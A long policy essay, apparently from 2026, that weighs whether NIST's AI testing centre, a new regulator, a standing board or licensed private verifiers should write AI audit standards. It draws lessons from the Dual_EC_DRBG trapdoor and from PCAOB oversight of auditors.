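Computers need unpredictable numbers to create the secret keys that protect payments and private messages. Most get these numbers from an algorithm that starts with a secret number, called its state, and produces a stream of digits that look random. Anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the stream and the keys made from it.

In June 2006 NIST recommended four of these algorithms in a guideline called SP 800-90. The National Security Agency (NSA) had contributed two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which has great expertise in making codes but whose job also includes breaking them.

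Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way to add points on such a curve, so 3*P* means *P* + *P* + *P*. If the state is *s* and *x*( ) means a point's horizontal coordinate, then each round works as follows:

output = *x*(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next state = *x*(*sP*)

If nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related, nobody should be able to work out the state from the output. But suppose the person who chose the points secretly made *P* equal to *dQ* and kept the number *d*. Then:

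*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

That person could take one block of output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and multiply each candidate for *sQ* by *d*. One of the results would give the next state, which the person could identify by checking the results against later output. An ordinary computer could do this quickly, and the numbers would still look random to everyone else.

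The NSA supplied *P* and *Q*, and told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way.

NIST had two warnings before it published the guideline. In 2005, members of a private standards committee that included NIST and the NSA discussed the possible trapdoor. In early 2006, two independent studies showed that the algorithm's output wasn't random enough. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein later reminded NIST of these studies in comments on the cr.yp.to blog (2014).

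NIST could have fixed the lack of randomness by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. Discarding 128 bits instead of 16 would have left an attacker about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that. NIST added instructions for generating other points, but a product still had to include the NSA's points to get a government certificate.

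### The 2007 warning and the 2013 disclosures

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference how someone who knew *d* could predict the algorithm's output. They didn't claim that anyone had planted the trapdoor. When the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to their work in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

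A NIST employee later told reviewers that the agency should have asked whether to recommend an algorithm that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether this one did. NIST had thought a trapdoor unlikely, and the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. NIST also had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, so its staff concentrated on the other algorithms and relied on the NSA for this one.

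In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. By then, more than 50 government-certified cryptographic modules included it, and some versions of a popular software library from the security company RSA used it by default.

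Nobody has published *d*, so the trapdoor remains unproved. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the outside review, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created one. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another reviewer, saw many process failures but no clear signs of deliberate sabotage.

### What NIST changed

In February 2014 NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee to investigate. The committee recruited seven outside experts, including Felten, Lipner and Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. NIST gave them wide access, though the NSA had to clear its own correspondence before release and nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting.

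The experts found that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA and kept poor records of how it handled objections. In July 2014 NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its work openly, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. According to NIST, the committee also asked it to seek changes to its required dealings with the NSA where these hindered its independence.

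NIST removed the algorithm from its draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in 2015. It also began requiring its standards to acknowledge every NSA contribution. NIST (2014) reported that it was redesigning how it developed and tracked its cryptographic publications, and NIST (2015) described further changes to its investments and processes.

The review took about ten months from the first news stories to the committee's recommendations, according to the timetable in Kelsey (2015), a talk by a NIST cryptographer. But those stories came six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. Outside researchers had found both flaws before NIST published the guideline, so more public comment would probably not have helped. NIST had no rule that someone must resolve each objection before publication, and it lacked enough expertise to resolve them without the NSA.

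The reviewers also praised NIST's open competitions, in which researchers from around the world submit algorithms and try to break one another's. NIST later used this method to choose encryption that should resist quantum computers. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before NIST had adopted it.

### The overseer of financial auditors

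After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee accounting firms, which had mostly reviewed one another until then. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved Enron accounts that hid billions of dollars of debt. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company.

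The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Only two of the five may be current or former certified public accountants. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. It writes audit standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and can fine or ban them.

PCAOB inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, though it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

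Published inspection figures are much more useful than a firm's own assurances. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives the 2025 rates as 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025.

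A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that a company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risk areas, so the results may not represent a firm's work as a whole. Even so, many audits fail inspection in a field with accepted standards, trained staff and over twenty years of oversight, so people who rely on the first AI audits should probably expect worse results.

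An AI overseer would also have far fewer audits to compare. If it inspected one audit at each of five developers each year, and found two deficient in the first year and one in the second, the deficiency rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

### The leak to KPMG

Inspections work best when firms don't know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans to the firm. Others at the PCAOB later passed on lists of the audits it would inspect, and KPMG staff reviewed those audits before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner reported the scheme in 2017. The SEC charged six people, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the scheme and over staff cheating on training exams.

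None of the PCAOB's formal powers had uncovered the leak. An AI overseer would be at greater risk of leaks, because developers would value secret test questions and would most want to hire the people best able to write them.

### Who can remove the overseers?

Congress had tried to protect the PCAOB's members from political pressure by allowing the SEC to remove them only for serious misconduct or failure. The President was understood to have similarly limited power to remove the SEC's commissioners. A campaign group and a small Nevada accounting firm, which the PCAOB had criticised, argued that these limits left the President with too little control.

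In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that two layers of protection from dismissal were unconstitutional, and it removed the PCAOB members' layer. The board kept its other powers, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at any time.

The SEC has used its control over the PCAOB's membership under presidents of both parties. It announced an entirely new board in 2017, during President Trump's first term, and removed the chair in 2021, under President Biden. Another chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million.

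The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025 as part of a much larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, describes these changes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) and questions whether the fall in deficiencies from 20% to 8% reflects better audits.

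Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings after firms complained. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one, both in private. The new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%. Kramer puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000.

That calculation makes bad luck in earlier years an unlikely explanation for the fall, but a change in which audits the inspectors chose could still explain it. Flook also offers some evidence of real improvement, noting that preliminary findings had already pointed to better results in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. Kramer admits that the theory is speculative, and outsiders cannot test it because the law keeps the drafts and challenges secret.

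The PCAOB's recent record is mixed in other ways too. In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). But it has since created five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). It also revised its plans for new standards after inviting public comment on them for the first time, according to *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026).

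### Political direction of NIST's AI work

Elected governments are entitled to set NIST's priorities. President Biden gave it AI tasks, and President Trump cancelled some of them. A standard is at greater risk when officials alter or hide technical work, because readers can no longer tell a political choice from a measurement.

The Trump administration has ordered edits to the AI RMF and twice renamed NIST's testing centre. It has also intervened in the choice of the centre's director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but replaced Burns with Chris Fall within days. A department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* recounts a *Washington Post* report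 that the White House had objected to Burns's past work for Anthropic. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

The White House has also controlled what the centre can publish. In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the centre deleted the announcement a few days later because the White House said it would conflict with a planned executive order. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that the publication of model reviews had been paused while officials put the order into effect.

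The administration says it aims to balance innovation and security. Some of its defenders told Gold that it needs flexibility because fixed rules could soon be out of date. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that companies should have somewhere to get a model checked, but the government was "not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

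Each decision could have an innocent explanation, since new governments like to choose their own officials and some test results would help attackers. None of these reports alleges that officials changed a test score. But Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for the centre to study this and publish its findings where appropriate. If the White House can halt even that work, an auditor can't safely rely on the centre's reports for a yearly procedure.

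Politicians can also put pressure on the centre through its funding. The centre has about 30 staff and roughly $15 million this year. About a third of that money comes from a two-year loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A government that disliked the centre's findings could weaken it by not replacing the loan.

### Industry influence and the AI consortium

NIST can't write good AI standards without the companies that build AI models, because they have most of the models, computing power and experienced staff. It works with many of them through its AI consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 members. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members, along with non-profits and state and local governments.

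In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and reorganised its work into six groups. According to The National, NIST said the change reflected broader goals, including innovation and adoption, and would help carry out the President's AI Action Plan. NIST is restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so safety is still part of the work.

Organisations have to offer expertise, products, data or models to join, and individuals can't join. NIST says it screens applicants and then accepts them first-come, first-served. It hasn't announced any limit on how many seats one interest group may hold, whereas ANSI normally expects no group to hold more than a third of the seats on a safety committee.

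This matters more because the consortium does more than research. One of its groups works on NIST's "zero draft" for AI testing and another on templates for documentation. Suppose a developer persuades the testing group to require a test of the released version only "where practicable". A union that isn't a member might first see those words in the published draft, without knowing who proposed them. It could object then, and again when a private standards body took up the draft, but the developer would already have shaped the text under discussion.

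Members can't talk freely about the consortium either. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limits their public comments to a fixed statement, and members must submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them. The statement sensibly makes clear that NIST doesn't endorse members' products, but these rules could also stop a civil rights group from telling the public that companies had weakened a draft.

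AI companies have their own reasons to want a strong technical body in government. Gold found that much of the industry wants NIST's centre to be its main contact for testing, because of the centre's expertise and existing agreements. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, an action the company called overblown and not grounded in technical facts. A trusted public test could protect developers from that kind of decision, as well as protecting the public.

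Only participating companies would see the details of the new federal framework for evaluating advanced models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Politicians or companies could therefore weaken it without the public being able to tell.

### Safeguards that would help

Lipner's main remedy for Dual_EC_DRBG was to track every objection, as software companies track bugs, and resolve each one before publication. For an AI audit standard, NIST could publish a log of who proposed each important change, who objected and why NIST decided as it did. The log should cover the White House, other agencies and consortium members. It would reveal open lobbying by any of them, but not unrecorded private phone calls.

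The rule for NIST's mandatory federal security standards is a good model for handling political intervention. The President may reject or modify those standards but must publish a notice of doing so. If the same rule covered AI standards, a President could still overrule NIST's experts, but auditors would know when that happened.

Congress could also require NIST's centre to publish its evaluations, as it requires the PCAOB to publish inspection reports. It might give the centre 60 days to publish and let it withhold details that would help attackers. The law should require a public note whenever officials remove a finding after a complaint. The PCAOB keeps such challenges secret, so readers cannot judge its 2025 results.

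A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from politics. The centre would be harder to abolish, but the PCAOB was also written into law, and the SEC still replaced its members and cut its budget. *Free Enterprise Fund* limits how far Congress can protect an overseer's leaders from dismissal, so duties to publish may be more dependable than job protections.

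Compulsory fees would stop companies from withholding the centre's income, but the government could still cut it, as the PCAOB's budget cut shows. To limit industry influence, NIST could cap developers at a third of each drafting group and let members describe their disagreements in public. Staff who write secret tests could agree to wait a year before working for a developer they had tested. That might put off some good applicants, so the centre would probably have to pay more. Published recusals would handle past employment better than excluding everyone who has worked for a particular company.

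Some technical choices can be made in a way that lets outsiders check them without trusting anyone. Felten pointed out that NIST could have generated *P* and *Q* at random in a public ceremony, which would have removed any suspicion about them. An AI tester could publish a digital fingerprint of its secret questions before a test, then release the questions after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that neither officials nor a developer had swapped the questions after seeing the results, though the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the questions were good.

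## Should NIST write the audit standards, or someone else?

NIST is probably the best body to write the methods for AI audits, but a poor choice for deciding how much risk is acceptable or punishing developers. It knows a lot about measurement and could start without a new law. But its testing centre is small, lost two directors within four months in 2026, and answers to a White House that wants Americans to use more AI. Some people would instead give the job to a new regulator, an independent board or competing private verifiers, or would wait until people can measure AI risks better.

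### OpenAI's plan for NIST's centre

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to build up NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, and give it most of the standards work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the plan appeared the day after the White House's order on frontier models, and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the centre would write standards for technical assessments, certify the assessors and give grants to new ones. Developers above a capability threshold would need regular assessments from a certified organisation. Large developers would also hire an auditor every year to check that they were following the rules. These audits would use common standards so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions.

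OpenAI wants the centre to take on these jobs gradually. Congress would first make it permanent and give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Later, the most capable models would need an evaluation by the centre before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so a staff shortage at the centre would not delay a release past the deadline.

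The centre's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official instead of NIST's director. This might bring in more resources, but it would weaken the centre's ties to the measurement laboratory, which are much of the reason for choosing NIST. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to override state laws on the same risks, which would presumably end the Illinois audits.

### A regulator that can act on the results

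Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal the same month, which would give the main powers to an unnamed government "Agency". Within six months of the law's enactment, each large developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's risk estimate.

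Anthropic wants someone to write standards for these evaluators and explore licensing them, but does not say who should. To stop developers shopping for a lenient evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. An industry fund could pay the evaluators. Ideally, Anthropic would like the government to be able to do the evaluations itself one day.

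OpenAI would leave the decision to release a model with its developer, while Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic's options include letting the agency fine a developer or stop it from releasing more models, or requiring the agency to ask a court to do so. Under one optional safeguard, the agency could not act on a risk that both the developer and a properly qualified evaluator had found to be low, even if its own experts disagreed. A great deal would then depend on the standards for evaluators, which nobody has the job of writing.

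Other supporters of a regulator draw on financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that would set baseline standards for frontier AI auditors, accredit them, and fine them or withdraw their credentials for serious violations. Farley and Lansang (2025) call for compulsory audits by professional auditors, under standards that the government oversees.

Malta's technology regulator has written its own AI audit standards. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that existing ISO standards had no detailed guidance for AI and didn't provide for continuous monitoring. The regulator planned to use international standards once adequate ones existed. Malta's example shows that a new body doesn't need to wait for ISO, but the regulator wrote its standards before ChatGPT and didn't have to judge whether a model could help someone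 build a biological weapon.

A new American regulator would need an Act of Congress, then a budget and staff. The PCAOB got started quickly by adopting the accounting profession's existing audit standards in 2003, less than a year after Congress created it. An AI regulator could not do the same unless NIST or someone else had already written comparable standards.

### A board that keeps revising

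Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that a single standard, however good, would soon be out of date. Within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had given it a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, an outside program called AutoGPT used OpenAI's models to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no internal audit had tested for. Manheim and colleagues call today's inconsistent standards harmful because companies can ignore them and nobody is responsible for withdrawing the obsolete ones.

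One proposal is to create a permanent board of people who build audit methods and perform audits, with help from regulators and industry. The board would give guidance but not make regulations. FASB, the accounting board, does something similar when companies ask how to treat a new kind of transaction.

The AI board would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about training, with some minimum rules. Manheim and colleagues cite research finding that principles lead to better auditing, partly because auditors can use newer methods. But two auditors can interpret a broad outcome in NIST's AI RMF differently. A board could settle such a dispute, but only if it ruled before the developer released its model.

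Manheim and colleagues doubt that a body like NIST could keep up. They cite digital securities, where regulation and standards have lagged even though NIST regularly updates its cryptography standards and has published reports on blockchains. This is fairly weak evidence against NIST, because regulating securities is the SEC's job.

Their board would have its own conflicts of interest. An auditor on the board could push for the method their firm already sells. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board alone wouldn't prevent industry from capturing the process, and they leave open who would appoint and pay its members. The board would also need someone to give its guidance legal force, as the SEC does for FASB.

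### Verifiers that compete

Fathom, a non-profit, has spent two years developing the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, and licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. For example, the government might limit how much a model may help a beginner make a pathogen. One verifier might then run a randomised trial, while another hires biologists to attack the model's safeguards.

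A commentary in Fortune argued that a market for verification would draw engineers and security researchers into independent work. But competition could also reward verifiers for being lenient, and Fathom concedes that competition suits voluntary checks better than the compulsory ones Fathom wants for catastrophic risks.

Fathom wants the government to decide what counts as safe enough, and criticises OpenAI for asking the government to set only the method. The criticism is fair, but Fathom's approach leaves the government with the hardest part. Fathom also faults OpenAI for letting developers hire their own auditors instead of using licensed evaluators. This is true of the yearly compliance audit OpenAI proposes, but only certified organisations could carry out the separate technical assessments.

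Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed in their June draft that NIST's centre license the verifiers, but their FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new Under Secretary. Some states are starting more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of this approach in April, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

### Waiting for better measurement

The trade group TechNet told NTIA in 2023 that compulsory outside audits were premature. Recent research gives this view some support. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents didn't specify the auditor's role. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the few existing frameworks differ in their scope, measures and methods.

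If a standard required a bad test now, developers might spend years training models to pass it. That is a good reason not to require auditors to judge yet whether a model is safe enough, but a much weaker reason to delay compliance audits, because an auditor can already compare the date of a test with the date of a release.

Waiting also wouldn't stop the Illinois audits, which will start with or without a standard. Anthropic makes a similar argument about regulation in general, writing that waiting for perfect policy means "having none during a critical period".

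### How the candidates compare

| Who writes the standards | Technical skill | Speed | Independence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Strong on measurement, weaker on auditing a company's conduct | Can start now, but its first full zero draft took about 16 months | Doesn't depend on developers' fees, but the White House can direct it | None until a law, regulator or contract supplies it |
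| A new regulator | Has to recruit it | Slow to start, then able to set its own timetable | Depends on who appoints and funds it | The strongest |
| An independent board | Good, if auditors and researchers join | Quick to revise standards once it exists | Further from the White House, closer to industry | Comes from contracts or official recognition |
| Licensed verifiers | Potentially the best at new tests | Quick to change tests, but needs licensing rules first | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Comes from the licensing law |
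| Nobody yet | May improve with research | Slowest | Each auditor and client settle the method | None |

NIST's biggest advantage is that it already exists, with drafts on benchmarks and uplift trials, staff who write standards, and the legal authority to work on audit mechanisms. It can't make companies follow its work, but that is fairly easy to fix because others can require them to. Its budget and its dependence on the White House are harder to fix.

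### What the centre can afford

The figures below are for the testing centre, not for NIST as a whole:

| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| House Science Committee's bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Jay Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to that bill | $100 million |
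| The UK AI Security Institute, for comparison | about $80 million |

The British figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The UK institute isn't a regulator either, so enforcement work doesn't explain the gap.

The House committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would give the centre a basis in statute, so a future Commerce Secretary couldn't simply close it. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million. The bill would only authorise the money,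 and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year.

The President's request for 2027 would increase the centre's funding by $17 million but cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about $115 million, or 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The House's version would cut the laboratories slightly more. An audit standard needs statisticians and computer security experts from those laboratories, so the centre might not write it any faster even with more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* dates from November, so Congress still hadn't settled the funding more than a month into the fiscal year.

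Writing a standard costs much less than testing models or checking audits. If each expert costs $300,000 a year, a team of ten would cost $3 million a year. That is nearly a third of the centre's 2026 appropriation but about a ninth of the 2027 request. The work could also draw on the rest of NIST's AI budget. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's instruction to spend at least $55 million on AI research at NIST in 2026.

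The centre could not check many audits with its $10 million appropriation. If a moderate audit costs $1 million, repeating one in full at each of five developers would take half of the money. The remaining $5 million would have to cover all the centre's other work, and would pay for about 17 people at roughly $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

Staff may be harder to find than funding. ABC News reported that in November, four months after Chris Fall resigned, the centre still had no permanent head and other staff had left. NIST requires the centre's employees to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out many AI researchers.

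Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and he withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. OpenAI instead proposes giving the centre competitive pay and the flexible hiring rules that the government used for its semiconductor programme. That would help because the centre's staff could earn far more at the companies they test.

### Would NIST lose its neutrality?

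Developers can risk giving NIST's centre voluntary access to their unreleased models partly because it can't punish them. If a bad result could lead to a fine, a developer's lawyers would want to decide what the centre saw, and the developer's staff might stop asking NIST for advice. Industry groups value the present arrangement. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, CIO Dive reported.

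NIST's work on cybersecurity suggests a way around this. Its security requirements for contractors, SP 800-171, were not binding on their own. The Pentagon then wrote them into its contracts and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. NIST continued to write the requirements, but when the cost of the CMMC assessments caused an outcry, the Pentagon, rather than NIST, had to respond.

Something similar could work for AI. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. An agency could likewise require an audit that follows NIST's method. NIST wouldn't have to enforce anything, though the rule would only influence developers that wanted federal customers.

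The comparison with cybersecurity is imperfect because NIST could write SP 800-171 without access to contractors' networks, whereas its AI testers need access to developers' models. Companies also lobby harder over guidance they expect to become compulsory, so NIST would face more pressure even if another agency enforced the standard. NIST could protect the testing by keeping it separate from the standard-writing. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which already does much of the agency's work on AI guidelines, could write the audit standard while the centre continued to test models under voluntary agreements.

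NIST's duty to promote American AI is a more immediate threat to its neutrality. In March 2026, the centre's areas of focus included supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy and of American AI abroad (NIST, 2026). Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power in 1974, when it split up a commission that both promoted reactors and regulated their safety.

ABC News mentions the argument that the centre's closeness to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. That may be true, but a standard is only useful if people who distrust the current administration can rely on it too.

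### Dividing the work

Most of these proposals are compatible, because writing a test method, setting a limit and punishing a developer are separate jobs. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model gives useful answers to dangerous requests about biology:

- NIST writes the method. The tester must use the released version of the model, and the whole 95% range for the answer rate must fall below the limit.
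- Congress, or a regulator it creates, sets the limit at 5%.
- A licensed verifier writes 1,000 secret requests and runs the test.
- The regulator decides what happens if the model fails.

If the model gives a useful answer to 20 of the 1,000 requests, its true rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, so it passes. If it answers 45, the range is about 3.4% to 6.0%, and it fails even though its score of 4.5% is below the 5% limit. The developer could blame the regulator for the limit and the verifier for the requests, but NIST would have to defend only the statistics, which it is good at doing.

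A standing board could update the parts of the standards that change fastest, such as the list of attacks to try, and answer auditors' questions between NIST's revisions. Verifiers could compete to design tests harder than NIST's minimum. The argument for waiting would apply only to limits that nobody can yet measure reliably.

NIST could begin without Congress by writing a zero draft for compliance audits. To have the draft ready before the Illinois audits start, NIST would have to keep the subject narrow or publish an early version.

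NIST should then hand the draft to a private standards body, as it plans to do with its other zero drafts. The White House could still order NIST to change its own copy, but it couldn't make the private body do the same.
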